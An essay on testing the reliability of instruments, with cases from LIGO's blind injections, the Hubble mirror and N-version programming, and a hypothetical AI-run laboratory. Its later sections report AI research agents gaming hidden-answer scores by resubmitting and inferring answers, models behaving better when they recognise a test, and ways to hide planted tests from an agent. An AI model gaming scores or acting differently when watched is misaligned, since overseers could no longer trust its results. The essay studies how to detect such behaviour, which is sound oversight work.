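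Regnault's test could rule out a type of thermometer but could not prove a type correct. For example, thermometers whose needles were all stuck at 20°C would agree perfectly. Two types could also each pass the test and still disagree with each other. According to NYU, Regnault never established that air expands by equal amounts for equal rises in temperature. He also used mercury thermometers to make a small correction inside his air thermometers. This was reasonable because the correction involved very little air, so an error in it would hardly affect the result.

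Chang calls this kind of progress epistemic iteration. Scientists begin with a standard they know to be imperfect and use it to build a better one, which then corrects the first. "We start from where we stand," he said in *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, an episode of The HPS Podcast. People trusted early thermometers partly because the readings matched what felt hot or cold. Later they used thermometers to correct touch, since lukewarm water feels hot to a cold hand and cool to a hot one.

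According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Chang does not think that Regnault escaped the circle completely. Regnault could always have varied something else, and he had to judge when his instruments agreed well enough. This concedes part of what Collins says, but a judgement that scientists must defend with measurements is not merely a social agreement. Mercury, for example, failed Regnault's test regardless of what its supporters believed.

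### What the operator needs to know

Some of these strategies are of little use to an operator who does not understand her apparatus. She needs a list of what could go wrong to eliminate known errors, and she cannot tell whether the list is complete. She can rely on a theory of the instrument only if she understands it or trusts someone who does. Even a theory that nobody doubts, like the physics of X-ray diffraction in the A-Lab dispute, describes how an instrument works when it is properly built and used, and hers may not be.

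An operator who knows the subject can recognise a pattern too orderly to be a fault, even if she doesn't know how the instrument works. Galileo's telescope could produce false spots of light, but it was unlikely to produce spots that moved like moons. This argument is weaker for an AI agent that has learned from physics textbooks, because the agent could invent data that obey the known laws. If the operator uses a statistical argument, she must know how many attempts the apparatus made, including any it did not report.

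An operator can calibrate an instrument without knowing how it works if she has a sample of known composition. But someone must judge whether that sample resembles the unknown ones. For example, software that correctly identifies 50 familiar ordered crystals may still fail to distinguish an ordered crystal from its disordered counterpart.

Intervention also requires no knowledge of how the instrument works, as long as the operator can change the sample and predict the effect. She could mix sample 14 with an equal weight of an inert powder, which should halve the reported share of the target compound. If the figure stayed the same, she would know it did not depend on what was in the vial. If it halved, the software could still have named the wrong compound, because the powder would halve the share of any compound in the sample. She also has to change the thing being measured, not just the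 command sent to it. At Three Mile Island, switching the power to the stuck valve on and off would have changed the lamp as expected, even though the valve did not move.

The more causes of error two instruments share, the less their agreement confirms a result, and an operator may be unable to see what they share. Two machines from different manufacturers may look nothing alike yet use the same database of crystal structures. The operator needs reliable advice on what the machines have in common, though she does not need to understand either one in detail.

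Regnault's test requires the least of her. She can measure the same powder again after changing something that should not matter, such as its position in the instrument or the range of angles in the scan. A result that depends on such a choice is suspect. Simpson found signs of his heavy neutrino in another group's data by analysing only a narrow range of energies around the expected kink, but a later analysis showed that the fit failed badly outside that range.

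Suppose the operator remeasures all 27 reported successes in this way, and the software changes its answer for three of the false ones and one of the true ones. If she sets those four aside, 18 of the remaining 23 are true, and the predictive value rises from 70% to 78%. The software gives the same wrong answer every time for the other five false successes. To find them, she probably needs a chemist who can name the substances most easily mistaken for each target.

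## Testing the apparatus with answers the operator already knows

Once a chemist has named the substances most easily mistaken for each target, the operator can put some of them among the night's samples, in ordinary vials, and see whether the software reports a success. This is called a known-answer test because the operator already knows the correct result. It applies Franklin's strategy of calibration during the apparatus's normal work.

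As with any calibration, the planted case has to resemble real cases in whatever causes the errors. The apparatus must also be unable to distinguish the planted case from a real one. It can do this without any intent to deceive, for example if the program scans a reference rack for longer than the other racks, or if the software's training data included the pattern the operator uses to test it.

A copy of a real sample would satisfy both conditions, but the operator usually doesn't know what a real sample contains. Cases with known answers tend to be familiar ones, which are often the ones the apparatus handles best.

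### How much a clean record proves

Suppose the operator plants 60 powders that she knows are not the target, and the software correctly rejects every one. If its false-positive rate on such powders is *f*, and its errors are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *f*)⁶⁰. For a rate of 10% that chance is about 0.2%, so she can practically rule that rate out. For a rate of 5% it is about 5%, which is where statisticians conventionally stop ruling things out. In general, the highest failure rate that remains plausible after *n* passes is the solution of

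(1 − *f*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 95% confidence, then, 60 passes leave a failure rate of up to 5%. Getting the limit down to 1% takes 300 passes. Ten passes prove very little, since software that wrongly accepts one powder in ten has a 35% chance of getting through all ten tests.

The overnight laboratory's software would probably not get a clean record. With its false-positive rate of 10%, it should wrongly accept about six of the 60. The operator could then do something she could not do with her list alone, which is to work back to the share of syntheses that truly succeeded. If *s* is the share of attempts that the software reports as successes, and *h* is its hit rate, which she can measure by planting known successes, then

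*b* = (*s* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

With *s* at 27%, *h* at 95% and *f* at 10%, the base rate *b* is 20% and the predictive value is again 70%. However, six errors in 60 tests are compatible with any false-positive rate from about 4% to 20%. Over that range, the predictive value of her list falls from 89% to 33%. With 60 errors in 600 tests, it would range from about 77% to 60%. Known-answer tests can therefore show fairly quickly that an apparatus is hopeless, but it takes many of them to show how good it is.

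A planted case tests only the steps it passes through. If the operator places a known powder directly in the X-ray instrument, she tests the detector and the software but not the dispensing robot or the furnace, so the test cannot reveal a mix-up between vials.

### Control samples in clinical laboratories

Medical laboratories check their instruments every day with control samples whose concentration the staff already know. An analyser that measures glucose in patients' blood, for example, also measures glucose in control samples. Even a sound instrument gives slightly different results each time, so the staff measure the control repeatedly while the instrument is working well, then calculate the average of the results and their standard deviation, a measure of their spread. They plot later control results on a chart with limits at two and three standard deviations from the average. If a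 control result breaks the laboratory's rule for these limits, they hold back the patients' results until they find the cause.

The hard part is choosing the rule. In 1981 the clinical chemist James Westgard and his colleagues proposed a combination of rules that many laboratories still use in some form. The table compares part of that combination with two simpler rules, for a run with two control samples and normally distributed errors. The last column is for an instrument that has begun to read two standard deviations too high.

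| Rule for stopping the run | Sound runs stopped by mistake | Faulty runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either control is more than 2 standard deviations off | 8.9% | 75% |
| Either control is more than 3 standard deviations off | 0.5% | 29% |
| Either is more than 3 off, or both are more than 2 off in the same direction | 0.6% | 41% |

The first rule catches most faults, but it also stops about one sound run in eleven. Staff who see that many false alarms tend to repeat the control until it passes, and the rule then catches far fewer faults. The second rule has few false alarms but misses most faulty runs. The combined rule catches more faults than the second and adds almost no false alarms, because two controls rarely stray so far in the same direction by chance. A fault that lasts for three runs has a 79% chance of triggering the combined rule at least once. Westgard's other rules are based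 on patterns across several runs, such as ten results in a row on the same side of the average, which can expose a drift too small to break any single limit.

Control samples have limits. Manufacturers often make them from processed serum, which some analysers measure differently from fresh blood. A control also cannot show that a nurse labelled a tube with the wrong patient's name. Staff know which tubes are controls, but this matters little as long as the analyser processes every tube the same way.

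### LIGO's hidden signal

In 2010 physicists at LIGO used a known-answer test on themselves as well as on their instruments. LIGO's two detectors, in Louisiana and Washington State, each use lasers to compare the lengths of two long arms. The physicists imitate a gravitational wave by pushing a mirror at the end of an arm. *Validating gravitational-wave detections* (Biwer, Barker and colleagues, 2016) calls this a hardware injection. A blind injection is one that only a small team knows about.

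Jonah Kanner and Alan Weinstein, who both worked on the search, tell the story in *The Astrophysicists Who Faked It*, published in Nautilus. In 2009 LIGO and its Italian partner Virgo authorised a team of about five people to add false signals without telling anyone else, including much of the top management. Everyone else knew only that the team might add several signals, one or none. The injections would leave traces in certain data channels, which the other scientists promised not to check. A sealed envelope held the record of whether the team had added any signals.

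On September 16, 2010, an automatic alert woke Kanner at 2:40 a.m. The plots showed a loud "chirp", the rising tone that theory predicts when two black holes or neutron stars spiral together. Nine people discussed the signal by telephone for half an hour and then asked robotic telescopes to search the part of the sky it seemed to come from. That area was in the constellation Canis Major, so they called the signal the Big Dog.

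The analysts then estimated how often noise alone would produce such a match between the two detectors. Abadie, Abbott and colleagues (2011), in *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence*, used Weber's method of shifting one detector's record in time. A hundred shifts showed only that noise did this less than once in 23 years. They therefore tried every multiple of five seconds over four months of data, equivalent to about 200,000 years of observation. They found five accidental matches at least as strong as the Big Dog, or one every 40,000 years. Since they had searched six categories of event, they multiplied the rate by six to get about once in 7,000 years.

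All five of those matches paired the Big Dog's own signal in one detector with noise in the other. When the analysts left out the seconds around the event, they found no matches that strong. So their estimate of the noise depended on whether they counted the disputed signal as noise, a small version of Collins's regress. They published the more cautious estimate.

They also checked seismometers, microphones, magnetometers and other monitors, and found no local cause. One detector had recorded a loud glitch nine seconds before the end of the signal, but removing it from the data made no difference. After six months of work, they had written a paper announcing the discovery. According to LIGO, an independent committee reviewed the evidence, and the collaborations voted unanimously that it was good enough to publish. On March 14, 2011, in front of about 300 people and another 100 watching remotely,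 the director of the LIGO Laboratory opened the envelope and revealed that the Big Dog was a blind injection.

### What the drill could and could not test

One success provides almost no statistical evidence, since by the formula above it rules out only failure rates over 95%. LIGO measures how often its software finds signals by adding large numbers of simulated ones to the recorded data. Unlike those simulations, the drill tested whether the alert reached someone, whether the checks were adequate, and whether hundreds of scientists could agree on how much evidence was enough. Kanner and Weinstein think this agreement was the main benefit, because before 2011 it was unclear whether any level of evidence would satisfy the whole group.

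The drill tested whether the scientists would miss a signal. Because the right decision was to accept the Big Dog, it could not show whether they would have rejected an unfamiliar fault that looked like a wave. It also used a type of signal that theorists had already modelled, and LIGO acknowledged that the first real detection might look nothing like it. Pushing a mirror is not quite the same as a passing wave, but Biwer and colleagues describe the difference as well understood and important only at high frequencies. This answers Collins's objection about substitute signals better than Weber's critics could.

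The analysts knew throughout that the signal might be false. The test was still valid because they could not tell whether it was, and they would have had the same doubt about a real wave. Kanner and Weinstein argue that the doubt even helped, because it gave anyone eager for a discovery a reason to be careful and made anyone convinced that the detectors were too weak consider that a signal might be there.

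When the envelope was opened, the analysts' answer did not entirely match the answer key. They had concluded that two black holes had merged in the direction of Canis Major, but the injection team had meant to simulate a neutron star and a black hole elsewhere in the sky. Within hours the scientists found that the mistake was in the injection. The team had used old software with an outdated model of the wave and a wrong sign in the signal for one detector. An operator whose apparatus fails a known-answer test should therefore check the known answer too.

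An earlier round of drills had gone less smoothly. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) reports that one search found its hidden signal. In another, the injection team had happened to choose a time of strong ground vibration, and a filter for poor data removed the signal from the main list. The analysts planned to re-examine strong events that the filter had removed, but *Search for Gravitational Waves from Compact Binary Coalescence in LIGO and Virgo* (2010) reports that the organisers revealed the answer first, so nobody learned whether the analysts would have found the signal unaided.

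Drills of this kind take a lot of time and effort. *Gravitational Waves* (2012), a review of the field, calls the amount spent on the Big Dog exercise extreme. Biwer and colleagues reported that LIGO made no blind injections in the first observing run of its upgraded detectors and planned none for later runs. When those detectors recorded a real wave in September 2015, during a test period with no blind injections, the scientists still had to look through the secret channels, and they considered whether a disgruntled colleague had planted the signal. But they were able to use a checklist and a committee structure they already had from 2010.

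People can also forget that they planted a test case. Fong, Cannon and colleagues (2026, *GW070605*) re-analysed LIGO's old data with modern software and found what looked like two neutron stars merging on June 5, 2007. The software estimated that noise would produce such a strong candidate about once in a billion years. The event was missing from every list of injections, but they eventually found its trace in the channel that had controlled one of the mirrors and concluded that it was an undocumented blind injection. Nobody had expected to find it, because only one detector had been running and the searches of the time needed two. The signal was not noise, as the software had indicated, but without the record of the mirror's movement, researchers could have mistaken an 18-year-old test for a discovery.

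### Research agents and withheld answers

A known-answer test becomes less reliable when the apparatus receives its score and can try again. This happened in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues that Anthropic published in April 2026. Nine AI agents, all copies of Claude Opus 4.6, worked in parallel on one research problem and shared their findings and code. The problem was how a weak AI model can train a stronger one to perform better than the weak model does. It stands in for the problem of people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

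In the main task, a model had to judge which of two chatbot replies people had preferred. The score measured how much of the gap between the two models a training method closed:

score = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here *teacher* is the weak model's accuracy, *student* is the strong model's accuracy after the weak model has trained it, and *ceiling* is the strong model's accuracy when trained on the correct answers. If the teacher's accuracy were 60% and the ceiling were 80%, a student accuracy of 64.6% would give a score of 0.23, and 79.4% would give 0.97.

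The researchers removed the correct answers from the agents' computers. An agent sent its predictions to a remote server and received only a score. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. Their work took 800 hours of agent time and cost about $18,000.

Withholding the answers did not stop the agents from gaming the score. Some found accidental patterns in the test material that predicted the answers without using the weak model. Others resubmitted variations until one scored higher by chance, or used the scores to learn about the hidden answers. Wen and colleagues had tried to make the tests resistant to gaming, but none of them predicted what the agents would do. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten in hundreds of hours. Anthropic writes in its summary, *Automated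 Alignment Researchers* (2026), that it detected and disqualified such entries.

Repeated testing can produce a misleading score without any cheating. Suppose a supplier tries 100 versions of the overnight laboratory's software on the same 60 planted powders, and every version has a false-positive rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one version makes no more than one mistake. If the supplier kept only that version, its false-positive rate would appear to be below 2%, though it would still be 10%. The 3/*n* rule applies only to tests that weren't used to choose the version.

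The better evidence comes from tasks the agents had not worked on. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on mathematics and computer code, adjusting settings but not the methods themselves. According to Anthropic, the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where it still doubled the human result. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. So the best method did work beyond the original task, though the 0.97 overstated how well.

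The researchers also tried one idea on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this idea the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78, so the method with the top score might have done better. The researchers suspect that they had not extracted enough information from the larger model, and they tried only a simple way of doing so.

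### Hidden benchmarks in the follow-up study

A second Anthropic study, in August 2026, used stricter tests. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents develop training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small AI models. Five agents worked on each behaviour. The agents knew which benchmarks would count towards their score but never saw the questions, and they submitted a trained model rather than a list of answers. For each behaviour, the researchers also kept the existence of one benchmark secret from the agents.

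The method that scored highest on the visible benchmarks did better than no training on all ten hidden benchmarks. Beating no training is a modest standard, but it shows that the agents had not merely fitted their methods to the visible benchmarks. Such fitting was a danger, because when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, the results did not carry over to others.

Chen and colleagues then used the hidden benchmarks to choose which of the leading methods to examine further. As they note, this meant the hidden scores were no longer an independent test of the chosen methods. They therefore added an audit in which another AI model invents new situations and converses with the trained one. The chosen methods reduced the bad behaviour in almost every comparison.

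The researchers' check for side effects shows that passing a small test can mean little. A method failed if it clearly damaged the model's general abilities, which they measured partly with 200 prompts containing exact instructions. Scores on these prompts fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. All ten still passed, because with so few prompts the check could reliably detect only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points.

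An AI monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 of these cases, an agent had run the same model again, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported method. But the count includes only cheating the monitor could recognise, and Chen and colleagues caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### When the subject can recognise a test

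In 1985 Hugh Hansen and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control published a study in which they sent disguised samples to 13 laboratories that tested patients' urine for drugs. Some of the laboratories missed every disguised sample that contained cocaine. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew were part of an evaluation. Open tests had accurately measured the best work the laboratories could do rather than their usual work.

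Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to behave differently in tests than on the road. American regulators tested diesel engines indoors, with the car's wheels on rollers and the driver following a fixed schedule of speeds. The company's software checked for signs of a test, such as a steering wheel that did not turn while the wheels were moving. It ran the pollution controls fully during a test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the higher emissions in a 2014 study by putting measuring equipment in cars and driving them on roads. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after selling about 11 million cars with the software worldwide.

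The regulators' instruments had measured the exhaust correctly. Repeating the official test would only have strengthened the false conclusion, and the arithmetic shows why. If the apparatus recognises a share *r* of the planted cases and always gets those right, the tests show a failure rate of

(1 − *r*) × *f*

Suppose an AI agent running the overnight laboratory wrongly accepts 10% of failures in real work, but recognises 80% of the powders the operator plants as tests and reports those correctly. Her tests will show an error rate of about 2% on average. The agent has a 30% chance of passing all 60 tests, which would lead her to conclude that its error rate is at most 5%. A thousand more tests would bring her estimate closer to 2%, still well below the 10% rate in real work.

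AI models can often recognise tests. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues asked several models to tell records of tests from records of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92. Both did better when the records showed an agent carrying out a task than when they showed a conversation. Several newer generations have since replaced these models. The study also measured only whether models can recognise a test when asked, so it doesn't show whether they consider the possibility while working.

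A model's ability to recognise a test matters most if it changes the model's behaviour. Also in 2025, Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied how often models secretly broke rules. Models did so less often when their written reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test. By altering that reasoning, the researchers showed that this belief was partly why the models broke fewer rules. So a low rate of rule-breaking in tests may be partly due to models recognising the tests. In their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues guarded against this by rejecting any training method that made a model more likely to suspect an evaluation.

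One way to make tests harder to recognise is to build them from real work. The operator could save powders from past months that a crystallographer has since identified. She could then put them back among the new samples with ordinary labels, at random times and in small numbers, because a large batch of old compounds in one night would be easy to spot. She should record which vials she has planted in a notebook that the agent cannot read, so that none of them is later counted as a discovery.

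The other way is to examine the apparatus's ordinary output, as the researchers in West Virginia did when they tested the cars on the road. If the operator chooses which cases to check after the work is done, an agent cannot behave better on those cases than on the rest. But she then doesn't know the answers in advance and must find them by other means.

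## Second instruments and second opinions

When nobody knows the right answer in advance, the operator can look for it with another instrument, program or expert. The second source is an independent check only if it does not share the first one's causes of error.

Suppose the operator runs a second analysis program on the 27 reported successes and keeps only those that both programs accept. The second program has the same error rates as the first, so it accepts 95% of true successes and 10% of failures. If the two programs err independently, the second will accept on average 18.05 of the 19 true successes and 0.8 of the eight false ones. The predictive value rises from 70% to 18.05/18.85, or 96%, and the operator loses about one real compound.

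Now suppose both programs use the same database of crystal structures, and the second one therefore repeats half of the first one's false positives. It accepts those four and 10% of the other four, which makes 4.4. The predictive value is then 18.05/22.45, or only 80%. If *c* is the share of false positives that the second program repeats because of a shared cause, the number of false successes that get past both programs is

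8 × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.1)

| Share repeated | False successes left | Predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.8 | 96% |
| 25% | 2.6 | 87% |
| 50% | 4.4 | 80% |
| 75% | 6.2 | 74% |
| 100% | 8 | 69% |

When the second program repeats every false positive, the list gets slightly worse, because the program still rejects the occasional true success.

Adding more programs that use the same database would hardly help, and a single independent program does better than any number of them. Programs that share the database would all accept the same four false successes, so the predictive value could not exceed 19/23, or 83%, even if they never rejected a true success.

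The operator can test for shared errors with planted samples. If she plants 600 powders she knows are not the target, each program should wrongly accept about 60. Independent programs would both accept only about six of the same powders, whereas programs that share half their false positives would both accept about 33.

### Programs that fail together

In the late 1970s, computer scientists proposed N-version programming as a way to make software more reliable. Several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. How well this works depends on how often the versions fail at the same time.

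Knight and Leveson published a test of this in 1986, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had students at two universities, in Virginia and California, write programs for a simple anti-missile system that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. They produced 27 programs that passed 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each program on a million random cases and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

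Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But in 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed on the same input. If they had failed independently, there would have been about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In two cases, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the mistakes came from the geometry. To decide whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form at one of the points. The angle is 180 degrees if that point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at one end. More than one programmer forgot one of these cases. One of their programs failed 231 times and another failed 37 times, and whenever the second failed, so did the first. The common faults that Knight and Leveson examined all involved programs from both universities, so a shared teacher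 cannot explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are simply harder, and that people tend to make mistakes on the same parts.

The experiment drew years of criticism, mostly from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the method's inventors, and his former students. Knight and Leveson quote their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The critics argued that the program was too small, that students had written it as a class project without a strict development method, and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment that had found very few identical faults.

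Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The UCLA experiment that found few identical faults had not tested whether programs failed on the same inputs, which can happen even when their faults look unrelated. Their strongest evidence was a NASA-led study of 20 programs, which used a development method close to the one the critics recommended and also found that failures were not independent.

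The critics objected that programs which fail in different ways should not count as a failed vote, because the system can detect that they disagree. Knight and Leveson answered that a safety system has to keep working, so detecting a disagreement is not enough. The overnight laboratory's operator can wait, so a disagreement over sample 14 is a useful warning to her even if both programs are wrong.

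Voting still helped in Knight and Leveson's experiment. An average program failed on about 700 of the million test cases, and an average group of three failed on about 40. If programs with the same individual failure rates had failed independently, an average group of three would have failed on only about one case, so an engineer who assumed independence would have expected the vote to be about 40 times more reliable than it was.

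Nobody can directly test the assumption for systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* makes this argument about software on which lives depend. American aviation regulators have interpreted "extremely improbable" as no more than one failure in a billion hours, which is over 100,000 years.

### The same experiment with AI agents

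In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. They used five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their 69 attempts passed the acceptance tests. Two or more programs failed on the same case 429 times in a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

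Many of the agents made the same mistake. One condition in the specification is whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle that encloses them. These agents' programs instead calculated the circle through all three points, which can be much larger. The mistake appeared in all three languages and with several agent systems, so the errors varied less than the tools did.

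Voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which accounted for more than half of the failures by individual programs. The worst program failed 10,469 times, while the worst group of three failed 419 times. Voting cannot correct a mistake that two of the three programs share.

### The Hubble mirror

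An operator may also disbelieve a good independent check. The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in April 1990, and within two months NASA announced that it could not focus properly. NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990) gives the findings of a board chaired by Lew Allen, the director of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. The telescope's main mirror, 2.4 metres across, was too flat towards the edge, and the error was ten times larger than the specification allowed.

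The manufacturer, Perkin-Elmer, had tested the mirror during polishing with a null corrector, a device that alters the light so that a mirror with the correct, complicated curve looks like part of a simple sphere. Any remaining distortion shows the technicians where to polish. Perkin-Elmer relied on a reflective null corrector, made of two small mirrors and a lens. The lens was 1.3 millimetres out of place, so the technicians polished the mirror very precisely into the wrong shape.

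The board found no records of the misassembly but worked out the likely cause. Technicians positioned the lens with a metal rod of known length. They located the end of the rod by reflecting light from it through a small hole in a cap. Some of the cap's non-reflective coating had broken away beside the hole, and the light probably reflected from the cap instead of the rod. The adjusting screws then could not move the lens far enough, so technicians added spacers. The board thought the need for spacers alone should have prompted a thorough search for the cause.

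Two other devices showed the error:

| Device | Its purpose | Why Perkin-Elmer dismissed its reading |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse null corrector | To imitate a perfect mirror while technicians aligned the main device | They blamed errors in the spacing of its own lenses |
| Refractive null corrector | To measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror | They thought it less precise than the main device |

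The mirror's error was about 0.4 wavelengths of the test light. The board found that the refractive device was accurate to within 0.02 wavelengths and the inverse device to within 0.14, so either could detect the error without matching the main device's precision. Perkin-Elmer had looked for a second test as precise as the first, decided that none existed, and ignored cruder tests that would have been good enough.

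The two devices were also built differently, and both indicated the same kind of distortion. It would have been an odd coincidence if both were faulty in the same way, much as Hacking argued about microscopes. But the people who saw the readings worked with little technical supervision, and the company's optical designers told the board they had not known about the conflicting data. According to the Los Angeles Times (1990), Allen said senior staff dismissed the data as the product of faulty test equipment. The project was also late, over budget and at risk of cancellation, which made another round of tests unattractive.

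The operator can avoid explaining away a disagreement between two instruments by deciding, before she makes the second measurement, how large a disagreement would make her stop. If she decides afterwards, she can nearly always find a reason to blame the instrument that gave the unwelcome reading.

### Neutrinos that seemed faster than light

Physicists on the OPERA experiment faced the opposite situation in 2011, when the unwelcome result came from their main instrument. OPERA, at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, detected neutrinos, particles that pass through rock almost unhindered. The neutrinos came from CERN, near Geneva, about 730 kilometres away, a distance that light covers in 2.4 milliseconds. In September the team reported that they were arriving about 60 nanoseconds sooner than light would, with an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds. The team had searched for a mistake for months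 and asked other physicists to examine the result.

One possible source of error was the length of the pulses that produced the neutrinos, which made it hard to tell exactly when each neutrino had set out. CERN therefore sent much shorter pulses that autumn. OPERA detected 20 neutrinos from them, again about 62 nanoseconds early. This ruled out a mistake about the shape of the pulses, but the new run used the same clock and cables at Gran Sasso.

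The team then found two faults in its timing. An optical fibre that carried the GPS time signal to OPERA's main clock was not fully plugged in. This delayed the signal by about 73 nanoseconds, so the clock was behind and recorded each arrival too early. The clock's oscillator also ticked slightly too fast, which made the neutrinos seem to arrive about 15 nanoseconds later. The smaller error partly offset the larger one, and together they accounted for nearly the whole anomaly.

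Measurements by other experiments at Gran Sasso supported this explanation. The team compared OPERA's clock with that of LVD, a nearby detector, using cosmic-ray particles that had crossed both. The clocks had shifted by about 73 nanoseconds relative to each other from 2008 until the end of 2011. Another experiment, ICARUS, had timed seven neutrinos from the short pulses and found that they arrived when light would have. In May 2012, OPERA and three other experiments timed a new set of pulses, and all four results agreed with the speed of light.

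The comparison with LVD was especially useful because it did not involve CERN or neutrinos, so it tested the clock separately from everything else. It used a few particles from space to show when the fault had begun. The OPERA team had earlier repeated its own measurement with better pulses, which gave it more confidence in a false result.

OPERA's result received this scrutiny because it contradicted a theory that physicists trusted. The main test of Hubble's mirror received much less scrutiny because it gave the result everyone wanted.

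### Mistakes that AI models share

An operator can now get a second opinion cheaply by asking another AI model to review an agent's work, as some researchers do with AI-written papers. How much this helps depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

Language models often make the same mistakes on multiple-choice tests. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Random choices among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, below the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of them, but counting votes could not show which one.

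Models can agree on a wrong answer because they learned the same misconception or because the question makes that answer tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) accounts for this by comparing each pair's agreement with how often other models choose the same wrong answer to that question. If the operator chooses a reviewer model with different training, it may avoid a shared misconception, but a misleading diffraction pattern could still fool any model that sees only the pattern.

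Forecasts show the same problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For human forecasters it gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3, though that comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough. If every pair among *n* forecasters has an error correlation of *r*, and all are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts is as good as averaging

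*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent ones. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters, and three people with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 2.1. As the number grows, the value approaches 1/*r*. A thousand such models would therefore be worth only about 1.3 independent forecasters, while a thousand such people would be worth about five.

Using different models helps somewhat. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. On average, a vote among five programs raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, compared with 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Asking the models to reason step by step or to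 be unconventional made almost no difference. No combination beat the best single model, so an operator with a fixed budget might do better by buying the best model first.

The evidence conflicts on whether better models make more independent reviewers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they agreed more often if they were more accurate overall or came from the same developer. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so both findings may be right. An operator who needs to know how independent her own two models are should test them on planted samples.

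### Debate before a less expert judge

Debate is intended to help an operator who must choose between two models' conflicting answers but lacks the expertise to evaluate either. Two AI systems defend opposing answers and attack each other's arguments, and a less expert judge decides which is right. *The Oversight Game* (2025) credits the idea to a 2018 proposal by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues.

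In the overnight laboratory, one system might argue that sample 14 is the predicted ordered compound, and a second that it is a known disordered one. The operator may be unable to judge the whole analysis, but if the second system points out that an ordered crystal should produce a peak at a certain angle, she can look for that peak. The method relies on the hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it.

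Irving and colleagues supported this with a result from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Each debater attacks the weakest step in the other's argument, then the weakest part of that step, until only a small claim remains for the judge to check. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge limited to fairly quick checks can reach the right answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE, which researchers believe includes problems that no one could solve quickly alone. Real models do not play perfectly, and an experiment may depend on a fact that neither debater can establish by argument.

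Early experiments with debate were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% when they had only the question and the possible answers. The debaters could quote from the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. These quotations may have helped the judges considerably, and an operator will not always have anything like them.

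Debate has helped less when the debaters have no text that is hidden from the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes an earlier study that extended debate to mathematics, coding, logic and questions with images. In that study, debate's gains over consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, were smaller. The 2026 paper tests weaker judges in fields where researchers can check the answers. Accuracy can only be measured with such questions, so it remains unclear how well debate works on questions that nobody can check.

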